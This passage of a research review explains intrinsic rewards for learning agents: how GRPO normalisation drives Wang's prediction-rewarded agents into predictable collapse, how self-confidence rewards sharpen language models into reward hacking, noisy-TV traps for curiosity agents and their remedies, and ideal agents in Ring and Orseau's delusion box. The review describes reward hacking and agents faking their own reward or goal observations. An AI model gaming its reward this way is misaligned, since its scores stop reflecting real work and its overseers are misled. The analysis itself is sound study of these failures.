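The bound of 0.1 holds but offers no protection. Wang points out that a well-known 1999 theorem, under which rewards of a similar form leave the best policy unchanged, does not apply here. The theorem requires a score that does not depend on the agent's policy, but the agent writes the predictions itself.

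### How dividing by the spread cancels the coefficient

Wang trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method for language models. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, here four, and judges each attempt against the others. If R is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

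In this example, four attempts all fail the task, with total prediction scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The table shows what happens with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.01.

| Attempt | Score | Reward minus mean (0.1) | Advantage (0.1) | Reward minus mean (0.01) | Advantage (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.005 | −1 |
| B | 1 | +0.05 | +1 | +0.005 | +1 |
| C | 1 | +0.05 | +1 | +0.005 | +1 |
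| D | 0 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.005 | −1 |

The standard deviation is 0.05 with the larger coefficient and 0.005 with the smaller one, so the division gives the same advantages in both cases. In general, a coefficient λ multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. A designer therefore can't weaken the effect of the prediction reward in this group by making it ten times smaller.

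If attempt A had succeeded, the rewards with a coefficient of 0.1 would be 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages 1.73, −0.57, −0.57 and −0.59. Among the failed attempts, good predictions would then raise the advantage by only about 0.02. The prediction reward is therefore negligible when any attempt in the group succeeds, but it is decisive when all of them fail, which is common when the agent is weak or the task is hard.

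Two details of Wang's set-up complicate the algebra. First, agents lose 0.1 points for an invalid action. These penalties add to the spread of rewards, so the coefficient cancels cleanly only when differences in prediction are much larger than differences in penalties. Second, the software compares individual steps, not whole attempts. Four attempts of up to 50 steps give up to 200 rewards, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of all of them. The limit on the total change within an episode is irrelevant because the software never computes that total. Larger pools also allow more extreme advantages, since one value among 200 can lie about 14 standard deviations from the mean, while one among four always lies less than 2 away. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

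### Eleven collapses

The study comprises 74 training runs. Wang registered predictions about them by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one before the run finished, so readers can check that nobody rewrote it afterwards. Eleven runs kept the prediction reward throughout and used GRPO's usual normalisation with no countermeasure, and all eleven collapsed. They covered all three model sizes, three coefficients, three group sizes and a variant of GRPO that forms groups differently.

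On ALFWorld, the collapsed agents predicted their next observation with almost perfect accuracy, used all 50 steps and completed almost no tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 34% success after 25 rounds of training, then fell to zero by round 85. The 8-billion model peaked at 41% and reached zero by round 65, while the smallest model never improved and was at zero by round 30. Wang had predicted that larger models would take longer to collapse, but the 8-billion model collapsed before the 4-billion one, perhaps because it learned faster how to make itself predictable.

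Wang replayed 12 episodes with a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model and 12 with a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It also made far fewer invalid moves (0.5% compared with 17%). Someone monitoring only predictions and answer format would have thought the collapsed agent was better.

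The collapse reinforces itself. When every attempt in a group fails, training rewards only predictability, which pushes the agent towards familiar places and actions. The agent then succeeds less often, so more groups contain only failures. In two runs where Wang tracked the share of such groups, it rose to 100%, at which point the task reward no longer influenced training.

The coefficient made no difference, as the algebra implies. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 respectively, and the success rate ended at 1%, 0% and 1%.

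Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on 140 test tasks. All runs used the same random seed.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 42.9% |
| Task and prediction rewards | 0.7% |
| Task and prediction rewards, no division | 52.9% |
| Task reward only, no division | 57.9% |

Of the two agents without division, the one with the prediction reward did slightly worse, but the difference is within the uncertainty. So the prediction reward brought no measurable benefit even when it did no harm.

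Other variants support the same explanation. Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, and left success at 40.7%. Three other training algorithms, which do not divide by the standard deviation within a group, did not collapse with the prediction reward, while the GRPO variant that keeps the division did. Phasing the reward out early, while the agent was still improving, also prevented the collapse, but no fix tried after the collapse worked. When Wang removed the division 70 rounds after an agent had first reached zero, it completed no tasks in 11 further tests, because the task reward has nothing to reinforce if the agent never succeeds.

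Wang also replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that varied just as much. Success in tests during training fell to 23%, compared with 50% for the matching baseline, but the agent never collapsed. Amplified noise is harmful, but the full collapse requires a reward that the agent can learn to increase, here by making its own surroundings predictable.

### The placebo

Many designers would answer that, instead of rewarding correct predictions, they should show the model the correct text and train it to write that text, as in ordinary language-model training. Wang tried this with the 4-billion model without changing the task reward or the normalisation. Success on the 140 tasks rose from 42.9% to 68.6%.

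The model seems to have benefited from the exercise of learning extra text, rather than from what the predictions taught it about the household. Wang tested this by training it on worthless texts instead. Success was 81.4% when correct predictions were shuffled to the wrong steps, 87.1% with words unrelated to ALFWorld in the same format, and 67.9% with bare random words. Extra training without any such texts gave 48.6%. The exercise may help by keeping the model from settling too early into fixed habits.

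The order of these results is less certain than the main point. Repeating the training on correct texts with two other seeds gave 57.9% and 52.1%, so chance explains much of the differences, and most of the placebos had only one full test. Training also became unstable with the 8-billion-parameter model. Two of three runs on correct texts collapsed to zero, and the third reached 85%. A run on shuffled texts reached 79.3% without collapsing.

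The prediction reward also failed in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Agents succeeded 1% of the time with the reward and 60% without it in the easier version, and 0.5% with it and 29% without it in the harder one. A third, artificial environment was so hard that the baseline agent did no better than chance, so it could not show whether the reward did harm. All the main results come from one family of fairly small models, one training framework and one way of scoring predictions, and most variants were run only once, with a quarter of the usual amount of training. The collapse is too consistent to be an accident of one run, and the algebra does not depend on the model. It is still not known how soon the collapse happens in other setups, or how much task reward is needed to prevent it.

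Wang calls this outcome the dark room problem in practice. The agents behave as the thought experiment describes, but for different reasons. A SMiRL agent gets the most reward by staying somewhere predictable, because every familiar state is rewarded. Wang's agents get no reward for staying, because their prediction reward is the change in score from one step to the next, which is zero once the score reaches 1. They were drawn towards predictability because the reward was normalised. With an unmodified reward, completing a task would always be worth far more.

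This also limits one of the defences against the dark room, which is that a creature with fixed preferences for food and light would leave. Wang's agents had a fixed reward of 10 for completing the task, but they could learn from it only when they succeeded, so an agent that had stopped succeeding could no longer learn from it.

### Training models on their own confidence

Another line of work rewards language models when their own output has low surprise, meaning that they assign it high probability. Training a model to solve mathematics problems normally requires correct answers to check against, and these become scarce as problems get harder. If a model is usually right when it is confident, its confidence could be used as the reward instead.

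*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) lists three methods, RENT, EM-RL and Intuitor, that take their rewards entirely from the model's own outputs. RENT rewards low entropy in the model's choice of each next word. One version of EM-RL rewards the average log-probability of the words the model wrote, which is the negative of the text's average surprisal. A related method, majority voting, has the model answer the same problem many times and rewards every answer that matches the most common one.

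Researchers have also rewarded low entropy outside mathematics. *Safety Instincts* (2025) finds that models with safety training give lower-entropy responses when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. Rewarding low entropy therefore strengthens refusals without anyone labeling which answers are safe. The method relies on the model already tending to refuse harmful requests.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards of this kind on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Early in training, on three sets of competition problems, majority voting matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly all the methods deteriorated even with settings tuned for each one, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

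Their explanation is that all these rewards strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of that majority answer. The odds go from 1.5 to 3, 6 and 12, and the probability rises to 75%, 86% and 92%, whether or not the answer is correct. He and colleagues prove that the probability converges to 1, provided the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely.

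They also trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong, and in 3 cases the answer changed. Training on any one of six problems that the model mostly got wrong led it to solve two other problems. Sharpening can therefore help on problems where the model's confidence is a reliable sign that its answer is right, even if the model trained on problems where its confidence was misplaced.

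How a model collapses depends on the details of the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model's answers became too short, because each extra word multiplies that probability by another number below 1. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003. Rewards that average entropy over the words led to repetition, because a model can easily predict the next word of a phrase that has already appeared several times. Models trained with majority voting or Intuitor's reward declined more slowly.

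### Why one answer takes over

With majority voting, a model may end up giving the same answer to every problem. Sharpening alone does not explain this, because a model that only became more certain of the answer it initially favored on each problem would still give different answers to different problems. He and colleagues also found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

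Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains both facts as a race between the model settling on an answer to each problem and the growth of a bias shared across problems. Some of a network's parameters affect mainly one problem, while others push all answers in the same direction, such as a general preference for a certain number. With N problems, a parameter specific to one problem receives only 1/N of the training signal, but a shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. Before the model settles, a small accidental bias towards one answer gains that answer a few more votes and so more reward, which strengthens the bias. If the model settles on each problem soon enough, the bias stops growing. Adding problems slows the settling but not the bias, so above a critical number of problems the model converges on the shared answer.

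In Ding's simulations with two possible answers, the critical number was about 536 problems in one typical setting. Halving the strength of the shared influence roughly quadrupled that number. Models that were confident from the start never collapsed.

Ding then trained a small network to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version built so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding put a shared bias back in, the collapses returned, and a strong bias made nearly every run fail. This is good evidence that the shared bias causes collapse, but the theory is less reliable at predicting when collapse will happen. Measurements taken before training correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse in 71% of cases, and the errors were usually predictions of too few collapses. A bonus for keeping the two answers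 equally common prevented the single-answer collapse but did not preserve accuracy, because the network divided its answers evenly according to some pattern unrelated to the task.

### Two routes to predictability

In both Wang's experiments and confidence training, the agent becomes highly predictable and useless while scoring very well on the measure that training rewards, but the causes differ. Wang's collapse disappears when the algorithm stops dividing by the group's standard deviation. In Ding's simulations with three answers per problem, GRPO and a simpler algorithm without the division collapse at the same number of problems. A confidence reward is highest when the model is completely certain, so it can cause collapse without any amplification from the division.

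One of Wang's runs rewarded the 4-billion-parameter model for stating high confidence in its predictions, with the division left in place. The model claimed full confidence almost at once, so the division had no differences between attempts to amplify. It did not collapse, though it completed only 38.6% of the test tasks. An agent can claim confidence without changing what it does. This differs from the mathematics experiments, where the reward depends on the probabilities of the answers themselves, so a model can raise it only by changing how it answers.

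Confidence training is therefore closer to SMiRL, and to the creature that learns to expect the dark. The same model produces the behaviour and the expectations, and each round of training brings the two closer together. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* separates the behaviour from the expectations by measuring how surprising each answer is to a second model, which is not trained on the answers. The method matched a standard technique that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, without using any such pairs.

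## The noisy television: agents paid for prediction error

An agent rewarded for prediction error seeks surprise, so it can fall into the opposite trap from a creature that avoids surprise. The standard example is a television showing random noise, which never stops rewarding the agent, like the coin in the earlier room.

To see why, suppose that o is the observation that follows an action, ō is the average of such observations, and ô is the agent's prediction. The expected squared error is then

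E‖o − ô‖² = E‖o − ō‖² + ‖ō − ô‖²

The first term is noise, the spread of the observations around their average. The second is the agent's error in estimating that average. Learning shrinks the second term to zero but cannot change the first. The reward therefore falls to zero on a transition that always has the same outcome, and settles at the noise level on a random one.

Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and a television has 100 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 per pixel, or 25 per picture. A new room starts with an error of 100, which halves on each visit. The total reward from a room is therefore at most 200, and the television gives that much in eight pictures. Ignoring travel time, the agent does best to visit each new room twice, while the reward there is above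 25, and then to stay in front of the television. In a world with many new rooms, it may explore well for a long time before it stops at the television.

The source of the error does not have to be random, as with the digits of π. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. Predicting where each key will land is so hard that the robot may never move on to other objects.

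### How far error alone can go

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested prediction error as a reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. Outside the mazes, it was the only reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can teach an agent to play. In *Breakout*, for example, a reward of 1 for every step the player stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

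The agents' models predicted features, a compressed description of the next screen. Models that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Random features, which come from a network whose random weights never change, worked surprisingly well. Agents that used them outscored a random player in 70% of the Atari games, compared with 75% for agents that used features from a network trained to recognise the agent's own actions.

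Some agents did much more than beat a random player. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the *Mario* agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

Burda and colleagues suggest that prediction error worked so well because game designers make games that keep showing players something new. The agents also learned to avoid dying, since death took them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. But curiosity did not always improve the score. In ordinary *Pong*, the rallies kept getting longer after the score stopped rising, so the agent was playing for bounces instead of points. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random ones.

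### A television with a remote control

None of these games seemed to trap the agents in noise, so the researchers built a nine-room maze to try to trap them. The agent started in the first room and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest. Without a reward for prediction error, it never found the goal. With that reward added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television on the wall and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically with both kinds of features they tested, though in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The goal probably helped, because once an agent has found it, the task reward competes with the prediction-error reward from the television.

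Within a few months, members of the same team found the trap in an ordinary game. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an error-seeking agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky actions", a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it could not predict which room it would see after its next step. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without curiosity.

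Very little randomness can create this trap if it changes most of what the agent sees, because the reward for prediction error can stay large. If the extra step happens with probability 0.1, the outcome has an average surprisal of only 0.47 bits, less than half that of a coin toss. But the squared error settles at 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the squared distance between two entirely different screens.

### Noise the agent watches and noise it makes

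Some noise occurs whatever the agent does, like leaves moving in a breeze, while other noise occurs only when the agent triggers it, for example by pressing a remote control or tossing a coin. Noise that is equally common after every action adds the same amount to the value of each one, so in principle it should not change which action is best. It can still mask the smaller errors that the agent could learn from. Triggered noise is worse, because it gives the agent an action that is always rewarded.

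*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of noise in a maze with four moving blocks along the route. The agent had no task reward and could see only a small area around itself. It used BYOL-Explore, a strong exploration method that rewards prediction error in learned features. Without noise, the agent got past all four blocks. When the blocks moved at random, it rarely got past the first two. It also did worse when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, whatever the agent did. In the last version, the random pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing, and it immediately got stuck choosing to do nothing over and over.

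### Keeping only what the agent affects

One remedy is to remove the noise before making predictions. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained an agent as follows:

1. An encoder turns each screen into a list of features.
2. A second network receives the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts both networks to improve the guess.
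3. A third network predicts the next screen's features from the current features and the action.
4. The agent's reward is the squared error of that prediction.

Leaves moving in the breeze do not help predict which action the agent took, so training does not push the encoder to represent them. The researchers tested this in a *Doom* maze where the goal was 270 steps away, replacing 40% of the image with white noise. Their agent still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, though it had managed the same task without the noise. However, the noise filled the same part of every frame whatever the agent did, so the test measured whether noise distracts the agent, not whether the agent seeks it out.

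This remedy fails when the agent has a remote control, as the television maze showed. The second network can distinguish "change the channel" from "do nothing" only by detecting that the picture has changed. Because the encoder processes each screen separately, the features must retain something of each picture to make the change detectable. The prediction then includes random content again, and the agent controls when that content appears.

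The encoder can also discard too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted their features to include things the agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. Training the encoder to guess the agent's own action does little to preserve this information. The large-scale study notes this weakness and describes features learned this way as only possibly sufficient.

Even with good features and no noise, the reward can run out too soon. After practising on the first level of *Mario*, the agent trained on the third but could not get past one difficult point. It could already predict almost everything before that point, so it had hardly any reward left, and its policy slowly deteriorated. The researchers compare this to boredom.

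### Predicting a fixed random network

Random network distillation gives the agent a deterministic prediction problem. A target network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same list from the same screen, but trains only on screens the agent has visited. The agent's reward is the predictor's error, which is high for unfamiliar screens and falls as they become familiar.

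Suppose a coin toss can produce only two screens, one with heads and one with tails. Each screen always gives the same list, so the predictor soon learns both lists. The reward then falls to almost zero even though nobody can predict the next toss, because the agent never has to predict which screen comes next.

If the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly on every possible screen, the agent would get no reward for finding new ones. Burda and colleagues checked for this with handwritten digits, training the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on the other digit was higher when it had seen fewer examples, so training on common images did not eliminate the error on rare ones.

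They then compared the random network with ordinary prediction error on six Atari games where rewards are hard to find. The two agents differed only in what the network had to predict. Every agent also received the game's own rewards. The table shows average scores at the end of training.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Random network | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
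| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The two bonuses did about equally well on *Venture*, and both did far better than no bonus. Their results differed widely on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the error-seeking agent had found a way to exploit the sticky actions. The best random-network agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

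Once these agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often stayed near dangerous objects, a habit the researchers call "dancing with skulls". They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that these situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agents' experience, so the predictor still makes errors on them. If so, the agents were attracted to rarity, the danger was incidental, and the same problem would arise even in a world without noise.

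The bonus also did little to help the agents plan far ahead. To finish the first level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors, although using them earlier earns immediate points. The agents rarely discovered this strategy.

The method fails when noise has very many possible outcomes. In the maze with moving blocks, the random-network agent coped well when the blocks moved at random, but did worse when random pixels covered some of the frames, and much worse when it could trigger the pixels itself. The predictor can become familiar with the two faces of a coin, but not with the vast number of images that random pixels can form.

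### Why counting does not help

A reward for novelty can also keep an agent watching a noisy television, even though it involves no prediction. Suppose that pressing a button shows one of a million equally likely pictures, and that the agent receives a reward of 1/√N for a picture it has now seen N times. After n presses, the probability that the next picture is new, and so earns the full reward of 1, is about e^(−n/1,000,000). This is 99% after 10,000 presses and 90% after 100,000.

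Almost every press therefore earns the full reward of 1. If the agent instead divided 10,000 steps evenly among 100 places in a building, it would visit each place 100 times, and each further visit would earn only 0.1. The reward for pressing the button would not fall that low until the agent had seen every picture about 100 times, which takes 100 million presses. A real screen can show far more than a million pictures.

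Counting can fail even with only four possible observations. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm may go off once, at a time the agent cannot know in advance, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display switches off. In play mode, it doesn't find out, but the display stays on and shows random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that produces them, so it learns nothing from watching the display.

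Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more always skips the inspection, because the display gives it a wider range of observations. Over 64 steps, the agent can get about 23 points in play mode, compared with at most about 16 after inspection. An agent that maximises surprisal also skips the inspection, however much weight it gives to the future. These results describe the best possible behaviour under each reward, so better training would make the problem worse.

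A designer who knows where the noise is can have the agent count something else, such as its own position. *Curiosity-Critic* tried this in its grid of learnable and random patterns. A random-network bonus based on the patterns drew the agent to the noisy half, just as ordinary prediction error did. When the bonus was based on the agent's position instead, the noisy half no longer drew it in. But late in training the agent spent only 52.8% of its time in the learnable half, hardly more than if it had wandered evenly over the grid, because counting positions gives no extra reward for places where there is something to learn.

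### Disagreement between models

Models trained on the same agent's experience tend to make different predictions about unfamiliar places. In 2019, Pathak and colleagues used the variance of five models' predictions as the agent's reward. Each model had different starting weights and trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience.

If the five models start by putting a coin's chance of heads at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the variance of their predictions is 0.08, and the agent has a reason to toss the coin. As they see more tosses, all five move towards 0.5. After 100 tosses, models that each learn from a random sample of the results would have a variance of about 0.0025. Their predictions would nearly agree, but the squared error of each would still be 0.25, a hundred times the variance, because individual tosses remain unpredictable.

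The first test of this method used handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A reward for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s than for the 0s, but the reward for disagreement fell to almost zero for both. The method also beat prediction error in the maze with the television and remote control, and the two did about equally well when the television was removed. On Atari games with sticky actions, the method outperformed earlier ones.

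The agent can calculate disagreement before it acts, because the reward does not depend on what happens next. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses this in a method called Plan2Explore. The agent simulates sequences of actions in its world model and learns to choose those whose outcomes its predictors disagree about.

Rewarding disagreement among models has its own weaknesses. Training many large models takes a lot of computation, and Jarrett and colleagues warn that the models often start giving the same outputs too early. The agent's curiosity then ends although it still has plenty to learn. Complicated noise causes the opposite problem, because the models need many samples before their predictions converge on the average, and the agent is rewarded while it collects them.

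### Subtracting the expected noise

In 2022, Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, which is to estimate the noise and subtract it. As Jarrett and colleagues describe it, the model predicts each pixel of the next screen and how much that pixel will vary. The reward is the squared error minus the total predicted variance. For the television with 100 pixels, a well-trained model predicts a total variance of 25, so the average reward is 25 − 25 = 0. This works whether the agent triggers the noise or only watches it, as long as the estimate is right.

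This method can fail because a pattern the model has not yet learned looks like noise. If the lock from the earlier room clicks on four of its eight turns, then until the model learns the cycle, its best prediction is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25, exactly as for the coin. If the variance estimate reaches 0.25 before the model learns the cycle, the reward falls to zero and the agent has no reason to keep turning the key. The method works well only if the model learns patterns faster than it learns to treat them as noise.

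Jarrett and colleagues also object that this method works with pixels, which limits the kinds of model a designer can use. Their own method avoids estimating the amount of noise.

### Explaining the noise in hindsight

Suppose someone bets that a die will land on six and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards they can infer that the die landed on another number, which explains the loss given the rules of the game. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that an agent should measure its understanding by how well it can explain an outcome afterwards.

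Their method adds a hindsight network, which sees the current state, the action and the outcome, and writes a short code z. A second network then reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and z. The agent's reward has two parts:

reward = reconstruction error / λ + dependence of z on the state and action

The constant λ sets the balance between the parts. Without the second part, z could be a copy of the outcome, so reconstruction would be perfect everywhere and the agent would never be curious. A third network, the critic, measures the dependence by learning to tell which code belongs to which state and action.

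For a coin, z can record "heads", which explains the outcome completely and is independent of the state and the action, so both parts of the reward are zero. For the lock, z could record "click", but the click depends on the lock's position in its cycle. If the agent's state includes that position, the critic can detect the connection, and the reward stays above zero until the model learns to predict the click without z. The method can thus distinguish the lock from the coin even when both have the same prediction error.

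The researchers prove that for a small enough λ, the reward is never less than the relative entropy between the real world and the agent's model, and that it falls to zero once the networks have learned perfectly. Prediction error has the same lower bound, but it may stay above zero even after perfect learning.

With hindsight added, BYOL-Explore got through the maze with triggered noise as well as it did without noise. It also did much better in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where banks reappear in random places and ordinary BYOL-Explore made almost no progress. The researchers note that an agent driven by prediction error would endlessly enter and leave mazes and drop bombs in that game. On *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions and no task reward, ordinary BYOL-Explore immediately stopped improving, while the version with hindsight explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions,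 the two versions did equally well.

The method still depends on several networks learning at the right speed. The agent is rewarded for noise until the hindsight network has learned to record it, and with random pixels on a quarter of the frames, the agent needed slightly longer to adapt. If the critic misses a connection between z and the state, the reward disappears while there is still something to learn. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the world exactly. The experiments were small, with three runs per setting in the main tests and one in a comparison across ten games. Hindsight helped in most of those games but not all.

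### Conditional Information Gain

In the most thorough recent test, the agent triggers the noise itself. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method, Conditional Information Gain, with six others. The new method builds on Plan2Explore, which scores each step of an imagined plan separately. Under Plan2Explore, a plan can therefore earn full reward several times for returning to the same uncertain corridor, although the agent would learn most of what it could there in one visit.

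Conditional Information Gain reduces the reward for such repeats. In simplified form, the reward for each step is

log(disagreement + noise level − overlap with earlier steps)

The noise level is estimated from the models' average errors. Suppose the disagreement is 1 and the noise level is 0.1. On the first visit there is no overlap, so the quantity in brackets is 1.1. If the next step is an exact repeat, the overlap is 1/1.1 = 0.91 and the quantity falls to 0.19. If the models instead disagree in a completely unrelated way, the quantity stays at 1.1.

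A small group of models limits how much information the full calculation can reward. If the agent explores to find out which of five models is right, it can gain at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. One detailed observation may identify the right model and leave nothing to reward on later steps. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by adding up the models' disagreements across all the features at each step and comparing the steps with one another. When they removed this part of the method in a maze task, the agent soon stopped exploring new areas.

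They tested the methods on twelve tasks without any task reward, with five runs of each. Seven tasks had no added noise. The other five let the agent change something in the picture at random:

- In two grid worlds, dropping an object gave the floor new random colours.
- In a third grid world, the same action changed the colour of an orb.
- In a maze with a four-legged robot, a certain movement changed the colours of the walls.
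- In a puzzle with nine buttons, pressing the middle one changed the colours of the robot arm.

The baselines included Plan2Explore, random network distillation and the 2017 method that keeps only what the agent affects. Another, APT, rewards states far from those the agent recently visited. E3B rewards novelty within a single episode, and the last baseline multiplies E3B's reward by Plan2Explore's.

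In the three noisy grid worlds, only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore still solved the tasks more than occasionally, and Conditional Information Gain solved more in all three. The success rates of the other five methods fell to nearly zero. One of these methods combined E3B and Plan2Explore, so including disagreement in the reward is not enough if another part of the reward still responds to noise. In the noisy robot maze, Conditional Information Gain explored nearly as much as it had without noise, while Plan2Explore's exploration dropped more.

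The noise did much less damage in the noisy button puzzle, perhaps because pressing the middle button also changes the puzzle. The combination of E3B and Plan2Explore did best, and even did better with the noise than without it. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

Conditional Information Gain had the highest average score across all twelve tasks. The estimated probability that it would outperform any given rival on a randomly chosen task was above 0.79. But in one grid world without noise, APT solved about twice as many tasks, though it lost this advantage completely once the agent could change the floor. In the button puzzle without noise, APT reached about as many configurations as Conditional Information Gain but needed roughly ten times as many button changes.

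Joseph and colleagues describe both their method and Plan2Explore as immune to the noise by construction, because the models' predictions eventually agree about anything random. Plan2Explore's losses in the robot maze suggest that this claim is too strong. Agreement takes time, and until then noise can still attract the agent or interfere with its learning. The new method's protection also comes from using disagreement, and it adds a better use of the remaining reward. The tests cover only plans of about 15 steps with one type of world model, and the computation required grows with the cube of the plan's length.

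Another method measures novelty by how states follow one another over time. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent using this method visited every state of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. The researchers compared its coverage with the maximum possible, so it is hard to know how much the same noise would have held back an agent rewarded for prediction error.

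## Ideal agents that seek knowledge

When an agent gets stuck at a noisy television, it is often hard to tell whether the problem is its drive or the network that was supposed to learn. Theorists separate the two by studying ideal agents, which learn and plan perfectly, so any failure comes from the drive.

The standard ideal agent is AIXI, developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI has unlimited computing power and starts by considering every world that a computer program could simulate. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a world halves its prior probability, so a world with a 100-bit program starts out 1,024 times as probable as one with a 110-bit program. After every observation, AIXI raises the probability of the worlds that predicted it and lowers that of the others. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.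 No real computer can run AIXI, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes it and its relatives as models of rational behaviour, not as practical methods.

AIXI's reward comes from its environment. Replacing that reward with any other function of what the agent has observed gives an ideal agent with a different drive.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave four such agents a way to deceive themselves. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, which runs the program on the world's output and passes the result to the agent. At first the program changes nothing. Ring and Orseau assume that the agents have explored enough to think the box probably exists.

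The reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box once it believes the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, that threshold is two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose the goal is to see the view from a mountain top. The climb takes ten steps, but the box can display the view after three. Faking the view is the better plan if the agent thinks the box has a probability above 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128, of working.

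The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 point for each observation it predicts correctly. While it learns, it makes roughly as many mistakes as there are bits of surprisal in the truth. If all the worlds with a delusion box have a total prior probability of 1/8, or 3 bits of surprisal, the agent needs about 3 mistakes to work out that it is in one of them. It might need 1,000 more to work out which. So after the first few mistakes, it in effect builds its own dark room by having the box show something predictable, and it never looks at the world again.

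The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some fixed future time. Its utility is minus the total prior probability of the worlds that still fit its history. The box doesn't help it do this. The agent wrote the box's program, so the output is the same in every world with a working box, and seeing it rules none of them out. To learn more, the agent has to look at the world behind the box. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that an agent cannot add new knowledge to its environment, because it already knows whatever it would add.

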